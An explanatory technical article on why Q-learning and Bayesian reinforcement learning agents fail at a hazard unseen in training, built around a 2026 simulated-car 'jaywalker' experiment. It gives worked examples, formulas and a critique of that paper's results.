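# How Q-learning and Bayesian reinforcement learning fail when a new hazard appears

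## What is a novel hazard, and how do the two kinds of learner choose actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a number as reward or penalty and adjusts its later choices. An agent can do almost perfectly in its training conditions and then fail in conditions that differ in one respect. If that difference is dangerous, the agent faces a novel hazard, which is a danger present at test time but absent from training. Either the kind of danger or the combination of circumstances may be new.

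A simulated car approaches a crossing with a traffic light. During training, pedestrians cross only while the car's light is red, but at test time a pedestrian crosses while it is green. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used this case to test two established kinds of learner, Q-learning and Bayesian reinforcement learning, and both nearly always failed. This example is simple enough to use for defining all the basic terms.

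### States, actions and returns

The agent chooses each action based on the state, which is a description of its current situation. The car's state has four parts: the distance to its destination (0 to 3), its speed (0 to 3), the colour of the light, and whether a pedestrian is present. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state the car can hold its speed, speed up or slow down. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the world moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The car's reward favours quick progress and penalises hitting a pedestrian.

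A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually discounted so that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps adds 8.1 to the return.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines the action value, or Q-value, as the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows a given policy from then on. Under the best possible policy, this is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). An agent that had Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in every state (the "greedy" choice), so the difficulty lies in estimating the values.

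### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates them from experience alone. In the version that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed, the agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, which for the car means 192 numbers. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

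The bracket is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If the old entry is 4, the reward is 0, the best entry for the next state is 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, then the bracket is 9 and the new entry is 6.5. Each update changes only one entry in the table, but over many runs the updates spread a crash penalty backwards from the crossing to the states that lead up to it.

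The literature calls this procedure model-free because it doesn't predict which state an action will lead to. The car stores only 192 numbers and has no record that braking reduces speed or that pedestrians and collisions are associated. While learning, it must also try actions that look inferior. A common method is ε-greedy choice, in which the car takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

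Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1, given bounded rewards and a suitable schedule of learning rates. The theorem also requires the experience to include infinitely many trials of every action in every state. The jaywalker case violates this condition because 16 of the car's 64 states pair a pedestrian with a green light, and training never reaches their 48 entries in the table. Those entries keep their starting values, which the proof takes as given.

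A table works for 64 states but not for camera images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network took in the last four frames of a video game and output one value for each available action. Training adjusted its weights to move the chosen action's value towards the same target as before, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), and the agent still mostly picked the action with the highest value. The DQN outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a later system had succeeded on 57 games by 2020, but also that a DQN trained on one of the games could not play another well.

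Switching from a table to a network matters a lot for a novel hazard, because a network uses the same weights to compute the values of all states. An update made in one state therefore also changes the values of states that the agent has never visited. The network's values for the jaywalker depend on what it learned in other states, whereas learning in those states would not change a table's entries for the jaywalker.

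### Bayesian reinforcement learning

A Q-value alone doesn't show how much experience it is based on, so an entry of 6.5 looks the same after one visit as after ten thousand. Bayesian reinforcement learning replaces single estimates with probability distributions. The designer chooses a prior, which expresses the agent's beliefs before any data, and Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior as data come in. The distribution can be over possible worlds or over possible action values, and the two designs work differently.

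In the model-based design, the unknowns are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that these are simple to track because the usual distributions amount to counts. For two outcomes, the standard choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Each observation adds 1 to the parameter of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the car tracks how often a pedestrian appears on green and starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every frequency as equally likely. After 1,000 green lights without a pedestrian, it has Beta(1, 1001), with a mean of 1/1002, or about 0.1 percent. If it had started from Beta(20, 20), the mean would be about 1.9 percent, so the prior still affects the estimate after a thousand observations. The Dirichlet distribution extends this method to more than two outcomes. The predicted probability of a next state is its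 count divided by the total count for that state and action.

A Bayesian agent still needs a way to choose actions using its posterior. The complete solution, the Bayes-adaptive model, treats the counts as part of the state and plans over how they will change, so the agent weighs both the reward of an action and the information it would bring. This usually takes too much computation. If any state can follow any other, the number of cases to consider grows as the number of states to the power of the planning horizon, so 64 states over five steps give about a billion cases.

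Practical agents therefore use approximations such as Thompson sampling. The agent draws one model at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that model were true, and updates the posterior with the result. Strens (2000) applied the idea to tasks with many steps. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) compared a Bayesian learner of this type with Q-learning in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square.

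The other design puts the distribution on the action values themselves, without a model of the world. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) stores four parameters for each pair of state and action instead of one Q-value. These parameters describe the agent's uncertainty about the mean and spread of the returns, which are assumed to follow a bell-shaped distribution. The paper treats beliefs about different pairs as independent, but acknowledges that this is probably false because the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow it.

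They then compared ways of choosing an action. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest mean and, as they point out, ignores the uncertainty. Under Q-value sampling, the agent draws one value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. A third rule adds a bonus for the information the agent expects to gain by trying an action. Both alternatives to the greedy rule use the uncertainty to explore, giving more chances to an action with a poorly known value because it might be better than it looks. That is sensible in training, where a mistake loses a few points, but at a crossing with a person on it, either rule can favour an action because it is untried.

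Exact Bayesian updating is usually infeasible with deep networks. A common substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. BootDQN+Prior is a well-known example. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods compute their training targets partly from their own value estimates, so, strictly speaking, they learn a distribution over the update rule rather than over the true action values. The paper also proves that the model-free Bayesian methods that existed at the time could end up arbitrarily far from the best Bayesian policy.

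### What the uncertainty is about

Returns vary for two easily confused reasons, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate with two thought experiments. The first runs the same policy many times in one known world. The returns differ between runs because the world involves chance, and more experience does not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. The second draws many worlds from the posterior, runs the policy repeatedly in each, and compares the average returns. These averages differ because the agent has not yet learned which world it is in. This is epistemic uncertainty, which would shrink with more data.

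Whether a pedestrian steps out at a red light on a particular run is a matter of chance, and ten thousand more runs will not make it predictable. The outcome of speeding up towards a pedestrian on green is uncertain because the car has never tried it, and a handful of trials would settle it. A measure that combines both kinds of uncertainty can be high at busy red lights, where data are plentiful, so it is a poor way to detect unfamiliar situations.

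A Bayesian car will stop for the jaywalker because of uncertainty only if it represents its epistemic uncertainty, that uncertainty rises when the pedestrian appears on green, and the car slows down in response. A design can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the next. For example, an agent using Dearden and colleagues' greedy rule has a full distribution over the value of each action but ignores the uncertainty when choosing one.

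### Three kinds of novelty

Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when the training process would never, or almost never, have produced it. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) object that this label doesn't specify what differs between training and test. The difference may be in the starting state, how the agent observes the world, how its policy is carried out, how the world responds to its actions, or the reward. An agent that is robust to one of these changes may not be robust to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results in which PIE-G, an agent controlling a simulated robot hand, kept roughly two thirds of its training success when the background and lighting moved in unfamiliar ways, but less than a fifth under a hard change of camera view.

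It also matters how much of a hazard the agent's state can represent. If the crossing is moved one step further from the destination and pedestrians still cross only on red, the car faces a known danger in a new place. It has already met pedestrians at a crossing and been penalised for hitting them, so it can use that experience if it generalises over position.

The jaywalker is a new combination of known features. The car has encountered pedestrians and green lights, but never together. This combination has its own state in the car's table, and the car can tell it apart from every other state.

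A fallen tree is a worse case than a pedestrian because the car's state records pedestrians but not trees. When the light is green, a road blocked by a tree produces the same state as a clear road, which the car has driven thousands of times. No measure of uncertainty computed from that state can rise before the car hits the tree, because its input has not changed. Hashash and colleagues acknowledge that hazards outside the list of states would need a different treatment, such as a method that expands the model itself, but they leave this outside the scope of their work. The boundary between hazards the state can and can't represent is less sharp when the car uses a camera. The tree changes the pixels, but the network may not have learned values that depend on that change.

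### Collisions and successes

Tests of such agents usually count outcomes over many runs. The collision rate is the share of runs that end in a crash, and the success rate is the share that reach the destination. The two may not add up to 100 percent because a run can also end with the car stopped when time runs out. A car that brakes at the start and never moves again has a collision rate and a success rate of zero. If the success rate is 5 percent, the other runs could have ended in crashes or with the car stopped.

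Real vehicles also fail by standing still. Hashash and colleagues recount that in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped abruptly in the middle of intersections. The company had to suspend its service. Counting only collisions would leave out this failure.

Average return, the other common measure, combines the success and crash rates using weights that the designer chooses. Suppose a success earns 10 points, a crash loses 10 and standing still earns 0. A car that succeeds in 60 percent of runs and crashes in the other 40 percent averages +2, so it ranks above a car that never moves. If a crash loses 100 points instead, the same car driving the same way averages −34 and ranks below the car that never moves.

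## What happened when a simulated car met a pedestrian crossing on green?

Hashash and colleagues published the jaywalker test in June 2026 to demonstrate their own method. They gave a Q-learning car a second system that watches for unexpected events and plans a response, then compared it with plain Q-learning and a Bayesian learner. Their car reached its destination in every test run, compared with 3 percent of runs for the plain Q-learner and 5 percent for the Bayesian learner. The experiment is small, however, and the paper omits several details needed to explain the two failures.

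### The set-up

The car approaches a crossing one unit before its destination. If it hits a pedestrian there, it loses 25 points and the run ends. Training lasted 6,000 episodes (runs from start to finish), in which pedestrians appeared only at red lights. All three learners had the same training data and reward function.

The action values started with a bias towards speed, to match the reward for approaching the destination quickly. This initial bias helps explain the crash.

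The car's control method comes from active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to keep its observations close to those it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Besides its Q-values, the car has a learned world model that gives probabilities for what will happen next. The car follows its Q-learning policy as long as events match these predictions. When they don't, a planner simulates other sequences of actions and shifts the car towards those with better predicted outcomes. Surprise triggers this switch. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the car then observed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.2.

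### One run, step by step

The authors describe one test run in detail. The car starts at distance 3 with speed 1. At step 2 it is about two units from its destination, still at speed 1, when a pedestrian appears on green. The Q-learner speeds up, hits the pedestrian at step 3 and loses 25 points. (A figure caption puts the crash at step 2, which makes no difference to the result.)

The car with the planner reaches the same position at step 2. Its surprise jumps to 0.29, above the threshold, and the planner takes control. The car slows from speed 1 to 0 and waits. Around step 11 or 12, the pedestrian clears the road, surprise drops to 0.19, and the Q-learning policy takes control again. The car arrives at step 14 with 22.9 points.

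This was an easy version of the hazard. At speed 1, a single "slow down" stops the car short of the crossing. At speed 2, the same action would presumably have left it moving at speed 1 towards a crossing one unit away. The paper gives no results for a faster approach or for a pedestrian who appears later, so the 100 percent result applies to a hazard the car can avoid by slowing down once and then staying stopped.

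The threshold also had little margin on either side. Surprise peaked at 0.29 and fell back to 0.19, so a threshold of 0.3 would have failed to detect the pedestrian, and one of 0.18 would have kept the planner running after the road was clear. The paper uses 0.2 throughout and leaves an adjustable threshold to future work.

### The scores

| Learner | Average reward in training | Average reward in the test | Success in the test | Steps that used inference |
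|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 78.0 | −21.8 | 3% | none |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 72.7 | −18.2 | 5% | all |
| Q-learning with surprise-triggered planning | 78.0 | 22.9 | 100% | 63.3% |

The difference between the planning car and the other two is too large to put down to luck, but the difference between 3 and 5 percent may not be. The paper calls this smaller difference a marginal improvement and doesn't state how many test runs were made. With 100 runs each, it would be three successes against five, which chance could easily produce.

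The paper also doesn't report a collision rate, so the table doesn't separate crashes from runs in which the car stalled. The average rewards give a rough idea of how many failures were crashes. Suppose a successful test run earned between 22.9, the planning car's score, and 78.0, the training average. The Q-learner's failed runs must then have averaged between −23 and −25, about what they would score if nearly all of them ended in the 25-point penalty. The same calculation for the Bayesian learner gives −20 to −23, so more of its failures may not have been crashes. This is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't give the reward for a step spent standing still. Waiting seems to lose many points, judging by the planning car's score, so a stalled car might score as badly as a crashed one.

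Both cars scored 78.0 in training because the planning car uses Q-learning as its base policy and, according to the paper, both cars pursued the same objective. The planning car's score therefore probably describes the base policy alone. It doesn't show how well the complete system drives in ordinary traffic, where the planner might interrupt unnecessarily.

The paper's settings suggest that aleatoric uncertainty might often set off the planner. The rescaled surprise is 1 − exp(−0.425 × S), where S is the original surprise. A rescaled value of 0.2, which is enough to set off the planner, corresponds to S ≈ 0.53, or a probability of about 59 percent if S uses natural logarithms. Any event that the model considered no likelier than a coin toss would then set off the planner. If pedestrians turned up at half of all red lights, their arrival would count as surprising every time, even though the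 car had met them in thousands of training runs. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so it does not show how often this happened.

### Why the Q-learner sped up

Hashash and colleagues attribute the crash to overconfident generalisation. In training, the car learned to associate green lights with safe acceleration, and they argue that this association dominated when the pedestrian appeared.

Generalisation would be a natural explanation if the Q-learner used a neural network, but it most likely used a table, since there were only 64 states and no network is mentioned in the experiment. The table's entries for a green light with a pedestrian would then have kept their starting values, which were biased towards speed, and this may be why the car accelerated.

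A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. They tracked how the planning car's base policy changed over repeated meetings with the jaywalker. Before the first meeting, the probability of slowing down was 0.3, close to the 0.33 that an even choice among three actions would give. A strong learned association with acceleration should have made it much lower, whereas an untrained entry with a mild bias towards speed would give about this value.

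Even the 3 percent success rate is close to what guessing would achieve. A car that picks its actions at random succeeds only if it slows down immediately (probability 1/3) and then avoids speeding up for about eight steps while the pedestrian crosses (probability (2/3)^8, or about 4 percent). The combined probability is roughly 1 percent. This calculation is crude, since the paper doesn't explain where the variation between test runs came from, but it shows that a car can score 3 percent after learning very little.

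A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by starting the Q-learner's values with a bias towards braking. If it then stopped for the jaywalker, the original starting values would explain why it had accelerated. If it still accelerated, the paper's explanation would be much more plausible.

### An unspecified Bayesian rival

The result for the Bayesian learner is harder to interpret because the paper barely describes the learner, calling it a model-based approach that relies on inference-based planning. The simulation section gives no prior, planning horizon or rule for turning the posterior into an action, and the appendices contain only proofs of the paper's mathematical claims.

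These choices could decide the outcome, even between two cars that both use Bayesian reinforcement learning. One car might learn a separate reward for each of the 64 states. It would have no data on what happens if it keeps driving when the light is green and a pedestrian is on the road, so its prior would determine whether it brakes. Another car might learn that hitting a pedestrian loses it 25 points whatever the colour of the light, and that a pedestrian on the road will probably still be there a moment later. This car would have good reason to brake at its first jaywalker.

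For comparison, Sajid and colleagues specified their Bayesian learner in their earlier gridworld study. It started with Beta priors whose counts were all 1. In each episode, it drew 50 possible worlds from its posterior, solved each one and averaged the resulting action values. They conceded that a Bayesian learner with further design choices, such as explicit beliefs about which of several hidden contexts it is in, might do as well as their active inference agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, a leading figure in active inference, is an author of both studies, so the comparisons come from proponents of the method that performed better.

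Hashash and colleagues conclude from the 5 percent figure that uncertainty estimates are not enough without inference triggered by surprise. To support that, they would have to show whether the Bayesian car's uncertainty rose at the crossing. It may have stayed low when the pedestrian appeared, or it may have risen without affecting the car's choice of action. The reported numbers are consistent with either explanation.

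The paper also emphasises the difference between an agent that tries to survive and one that maximises the reward for its task. The two objectives differ little in this experiment, because the planning car's preferences were set to the reward function, including the crash penalty. Sajid and colleagues note that a reward function can be read as a set of preferences over outcomes, and vice versa, though they maintain that matching a distribution of preferred outcomes differs from maximising reward.

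### What the planning car already knew

Both cars had "the same reward function", but it did not give them the same information. The Q-learner receives the 25-point penalty only after it has hit someone, which had never happened on green. The planner can apply the penalty to a collision it predicts, so it could rank braking above driving on without having experienced a crash on green. This advantage of planning with a model probably explains a large part of the result, but any planner with access to the penalty would share it.

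The world model's estimates are more puzzling. Before the car had met any jaywalkers, the model's estimated probability of a pedestrian at distance 2 on a green light was 0.25. Training should have brought this close to zero. If half of the 6,000 episodes included a green light at that distance, the counting rule for a Beta prior of (1, 1) would give about 0.0003. Over the next 50 episodes, all with a jaywalker, the probability rose to 0.9. Under the same rule, a rise this fast means the original 0.25 was based on about eight observations if each episode added one, or fewer than 80 if each added ten. The thousands of earlier episodes without a jaywalker had therefore barely affected the estimate.

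One possible reason is that the figure describes what the model expected once a pedestrian was already on the road. Training never reached that situation, so the model's expectation would still have come from its prior. The paper doesn't discuss this explanation.

A lower prior probability of jaywalking would not have hurt detection, since a less expected pedestrian produces more surprise, but it could have hurt planning. To keep the car waiting, the model has to predict that the pedestrian may still be there at the next step. A model that had learned fully from its training data might have predicted an empty road and recommended driving on. The perfect score may therefore depend on a prior that made jaywalking fairly likely from the start, and the paper doesn't report any tests with a different prior.

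Their surprise figures don't quite agree either. They give the first meeting with the jaywalker a surprise of 1.95 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.25. Their formula converts 1.95 bits to 0.56, or to 0.44 if the surprise is first expressed in natural logarithms, but the run described above peaked at 0.29. All three values exceed the threshold, so the planner would have stepped in regardless. The mismatch mainly makes the experiment harder to reproduce.

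Over the same 50 episodes, the probability of slowing down rose from 0.3 to 0.92 and surprise fell to about 0.2 bits. The paper presents this as learning that continues after training, and the car did learn to handle the jaywalker without using the planner. But in those episodes, a pedestrian crossed at every green light. By the end, the model assigned an empty green road a probability of only 0.1, making it more surprising (3.3 bits) than the first jaywalker had been. The paper reports no test of the updated car on ordinary green lights, and no comparison with a Q-learner that learned from the same 50 episodes, crashing in some of them.

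### Detection without planning

Unlike the Q-learner, the planning car both detects the unusual event and works out what to do about it. Hashash and colleagues tested these two abilities only together. They did not test a car that followed its Q-values but had braking as a fallback action (a cautious action fixed in advance) whenever surprise passed 0.2.

Given the reported surprise values, such a car would have made the same moves. It would have stopped when the pedestrian appeared, stayed still while surprise remained above the threshold, and driven off once surprise fell to 0.19. The planner's simulated futures would have added nothing to its score. Since the car's state records whether a pedestrian is present, an even cruder rule, "stop for any pedestrian ahead", would also have worked, without a world model or any measure of surprise.

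Planning should matter where braking is the wrong response, such as when the car is already on the crossing or another vehicle is close behind. The test includes no such case. It supports the claim that detecting the jaywalker and slowing down prevents the crash, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from active inference.

The claim about efficiency is weaker still. The paper reports that its car used inference in 63.3 percent of steps, against 100 percent for the Bayesian learner, and calls this an improvement of over 36 percent. It explains the figure by a window of eight steps out of 14, but 8/14 is 57 percent. Elsewhere it says the car stood still from step 3 to 11, or from 3 to 12, which would give 64 or 71 percent. An average over many runs might come to 63.3 percent, but the paper doesn't give that explanation. The measure also ignores how much computation each step took,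 and it depends on how fast the pedestrian walks, because a slower one would keep the planner running for longer.

### Later work

No independent replication of the experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (September 2026) lists the original paper in its references.

Thomas, Hashash and Saad, three of the original authors, returned to the approach in August. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) proposes a framework in which vehicles and robots share their beliefs about the world over a wireless network. They warn that when an agent meets a novel scenario, late updates can destabilise its actions and cause safety violations. This applies directly to the jaywalker test, where the planner sits on a server at the edge of the network, although the original paper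 notes that it could also run on the car. The jaywalker simulation includes no communication delay. In the run the original paper describes, the car had one step between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision, so advice that arrived one step late would have come after the crash.

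## What does a Q-learner do in a situation it has never met?

A Q-learner with a lookup table acts on its starting values in a situation it has never met, because training has not changed the table's entries for that situation.

### A worked example

Suppose the car's table starts with 2 for speeding up, 1 for holding speed and 0 for slowing down in every state. During training, the car speeds up on a clear green road. For simplicity, the target of each update (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) is always 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves the entry for speeding up on that road halfway to 10.

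| Entry | Start | After 1 run | After 2 runs | After 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, clear road: speed up | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Green, pedestrian: speed up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Green, pedestrian: hold speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green, pedestrian: slow down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the jaywalker appears, the car compares the values 2, 1 and 0, and speeds up. The 9 does not affect the decision, and an untrained car would have done the same.

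More generally, after n updates towards a constant target T, an entry that started at Q₀ has the value

(1 − α)^n Q₀ + [1 − (1 − α)^n] T

The starting value has a weight of 1/8 after three updates and less than 0.1 percent after ten, so designers can usually ignore it in states the agent visits often. In a state the agent has never visited, there have been no updates, and the starting value has a weight of 1.

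If all the entries start at 0 instead, the three actions tie at the crossing. A program that takes the first of several equal values will choose whichever action its author listed first, while one that breaks ties at random will brake a third of the time. If slowing down starts at 2 and speeding up at 0, the car brakes. With enough training, these cars could drive almost identically in the conditions they trained in, so testing them there wouldn't show which ones will hit the jaywalker.

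When Sajid and colleagues set every reward to zero in their gridworld study, the Q-learner had nothing to learn from. Its values never changed, and it went round in a circle until it reached the limit of 15 moves. Designers can also specify what the agent does when an entry is missing, such as braking. In one experiment in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent looks up its recent history in a dictionary of actions and acts at random if it finds no match.

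### Why experience stays where it was gained

Van Roy's lecture notes *Q-Learning* (2025) show why a table behaves this way by treating it as a function with one adjustable parameter per entry. Q-learning changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the value being updated. In a table, that effect is 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for every other entry, so each update changes only that entry.

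Crash penalties spread backwards from the crossing only along transitions the agent has experienced, and no training run includes a green light with a pedestrian present.

A pure table therefore cannot transfer an association from clear green roads to green roads with a pedestrian. The explanation Hashash and colleagues give for their Q-learner's crash would require a learner whose states share parameters. In a table, the bias towards speed in the starting values would be enough on its own to cause the crash. A purely greedy car picks the action with the highest value, so a lead of 0.01 for speeding up has the same effect as a lead of 2.

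A tabular Q-learner can learn caution when its training includes the danger. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) trained one for 500,000 episodes on tasks where entering a catastrophic state ended the run. The learner started each episode in a random state and took a random action half the time, which gave it wide coverage of the table. Its learned values correlated at 0.98 or higher with the exact ones, and it reproduced what the paper calls a "safe zone". The catastrophes were simulated, so the learner could meet them without real harm.

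A car that kept learning after deployment would have to correct its table through real crashes. Suppose speeding up and holding speed both lead to a collision, which carries a 25-point penalty and ends the run. After the first crash, the entry for speeding up falls from 2 to −11.5. The next time the car is in that state, holding speed has the highest value, so the car crashes again and that entry falls from 1 to −12. The car brakes only on the third encounter. The entries for the other 15 states that pair a pedestrian with a green light still have their starting values.

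Gaps in the table become unavoidable as the state grows. *Adaptive hybrid coupling with operator inference, the overlapping Schwarz alternating method* (2026), which uses a deep Q-network in numerical simulation, notes that the number of state-action pairs grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Adding ten yes-or-no features to the car's state, such as rain or a parked van, would increase the table from 192 entries to 196,608. At 14 steps each, the 6,000 training episodes would provide 84,000 updates, so most entries would never change even if each update changed a different one.

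### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

Designers often set starting values high to make an agent explore. Van Roy shows why with an example that has one state and two actions. One action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. A greedy agent that starts with a value of −1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one takes the worse action forever, so it never corrects the −1.

Optimistic starting values avoid this problem. If every entry starts above anything the agent can earn, each action it tries earns less than its entry. The entry falls, another action now has the highest value, and the agent tries that one next. Van Roy reports that, in a version of the algorithm that computes exact averages over next states, the agent eventually takes only optimal actions if no entry starts below its true value. Ordinary Q-learning needs further adjustments, because an unlucky sample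 can push a value too low.

At a hazard, the same mechanism can make the car switch from a safe action to a dangerous one. Suppose every entry starts at 20, the car is still learning, and γ is 0.9. At its first jaywalker, all three actions tie, and the car happens to slow down. It stops safely and loses one point for waiting. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, so the entry for slowing down falls from 20 to 18.5. When the car next meets a jaywalker in that state, the entries for speeding up and holding speed are still at 20 because it hasn't tried either action, so it chooses one of them and drives on.

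*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey, had already pointed out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, because they either act at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically. One of its examples was R-max. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-max as adding a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any transition that the agent doesn't know well.

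Moldovan and Abbeel traced the problem to an assumption behind most guarantees for exploration. The assumption, called ergodicity, is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which roughly means it can recover from every mistake. This is false for a robot helicopter that can crash or a car that can kill someone. They proposed restricting exploration to policies from which the agent could still return to its starting point with a chosen probability. They also considered it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action in a state before visiting that state, which a Q-learner that stores its values in a table can't do.

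Pessimistic starting values have the opposite effect. If every entry starts at −20 and the car stops safely at its first jaywalker, the value of slowing down rises to −19.5 and the car will stop again next time. But pessimistic values also lead to poor exploration. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) reports that four standard exploration methods did significantly worse with starting values of −10 than with optimistic ones, often because small, distracting rewards led them to settle too early on a poor policy. The paper's own method did better with pessimistic values, but it doesn't rely on high starting values to explore.

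Neither optimistic nor pessimistic starting values help the first time an agent meets a new state. If all actions start at the same value, they tie in an unvisited state, whether that value is 20 or −20. Pessimism can keep an agent away from unknown states when it has a familiar alternative, but when the jaywalker steps out in front of the car, the car has only untried actions. To make the car brake, the designer has to favour braking over the other actions, and so must know in advance which action will be safe.

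### A stored value leaves out what happens next

A person who had never seen anyone cross on green would still brake, because they could foresee the collision. The Q-learner can't foresee it, because its entry for speeding up doesn't record what the car might hit.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, make a similar distinction in animal behaviour. They call storing such summaries "caching" and contrast it with tree search, which predicts the immediate result of each action and chains these predictions together. They associate caching with habits and tree search with deliberate, goal-directed behaviour.

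The evidence comes from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, for example by pairing them with illness, and test whether the rats still press. No food arrives during the test, so the rats can't learn from new outcomes. Moderately trained rats press less. After extensive training with one action and one reward, rats keep pressing much as before, as an agent relying on a cached value would, because the cached value of pressing doesn't include which food it leads to.

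The rats' habit came from long experience that had become outdated, whereas the car's entry for the jaywalker is not based on any experience. In both cases, a change in the world does not alter the stored number until the agent experiences the new result.

Tree search would let the car use what it knows about other situations. If it holds speed 1 from distance 2, it will reach the crossing. If its model predicts a 50 percent chance that the pedestrian will still be there, and a collision carries a 25-point penalty, the expected loss is 12.5 points. Slowing down loses perhaps one point for waiting, so the car brakes, provided its model predicts the car's movement and the pedestrian's reasonably well. Daw and colleagues point out that searching a deep tree takes time and memory and can introduce errors.

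They propose that the brain keeps both systems and relies on whichever has the more certain estimate. In their simulations, tree search gave more certain estimates early in training because each new experience immediately affected its estimates for all states, while the same information spread back through the cached values one step at a time. A basic Q-learner has neither a second system nor a measure of certainty for deciding when to use one.

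### A guess looks the same as a learned value

Suppose that after thousands of trials in a familiar state, the car has learned values of 2 for speeding up, 1 for holding speed and 0 for slowing down. It has the same values for the jaywalker, but has never tested them. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest value, regardless of how much experience supports it, so the car speeds up in both states.

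The simplest remedy is to count visits. For the car, this means storing another 192 numbers. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) uses such counts to add a bonus to each action value:

C / (N + 1)^M

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and C and M are positive constants. With C = 10 and M = 1, an untried action gets a bonus of 10, one with nine trials gets 1, and one with 999 trials gets 0.01. The agent's decision now depends on how much evidence it has about each action, but the bonus encourages it to explore the actions it has tried least.

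A cautious designer might instead subtract the same amount from the value of each untried action. In a state where the agent has tried some actions and not others, this would favour the familiar ones. But the car has tried none of the three actions in the state with the jaywalker, so their values all fall, from 2, 1 and 0 to −8, −9 and −10, and speeding up still ranks first.

Another approach is for the agent to ask for help when its highest and lowest Q-values are close, which *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists among earlier proposals for safe exploration. Such an agent might ask for help with the jaywalker in the worked example, where the values differ by only 2, but it would not if the starting bias were larger. It would also ask for help in familiar states where the choice of action matters little.

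The visit counts are a more direct signal, since all three are zero when the jaywalker appears. But any adjustment based on them would be the same for all three actions, so it could not change which one ranks first. The car therefore needs a separate rule to use the counts, such as braking whenever it has tried none of the available actions.

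## Why do learned action values spread so confidently to new situations?

Most agents compute action values from features, which are properties of the state such as the colour of the light, and apply the same feature weights in every state. This lets them act sensibly in states they have never visited. It also means that the car's action values when it meets the jaywalker come from what it learned separately about green lights and pedestrians.

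### A car with three weights

Suppose the car calculates the advantage of speeding up over slowing down as

advantage = w₀ + w_g × green + w_p × pedestrian

Here "green" is 1 at a green light and 0 at a red one, and "pedestrian" is 1 when someone is on the road and 0 otherwise. The car speeds up if the advantage is positive. To keep the example simple, a pedestrian crosses at every red light in training and never at a green one. Speeding up has an advantage of +4 at a green light and −1 at a red light with a pedestrian, so the weights must satisfy two equations:

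w₀ + w_g = 4
w₀ + w_p = −1

Two equations can't determine three weights. The advantage for the jaywalker is w₀ + w_g + w_p, which equals 3 − w₀, and w₀ can be anything. Two cars can therefore drive identically in training but respond differently to the jaywalker. A car with w₀ = 1 computes an advantage of +2 and speeds up, while a car with w₀ = 5 computes −2 and brakes.

The learning method therefore determines the weights. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes them in small steps that reduce the error. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here the weights are w₀ = 1, w_g = 3 and w_p = −2, so speeding up towards the jaywalker has an estimated advantage of +2, and the car speeds up.

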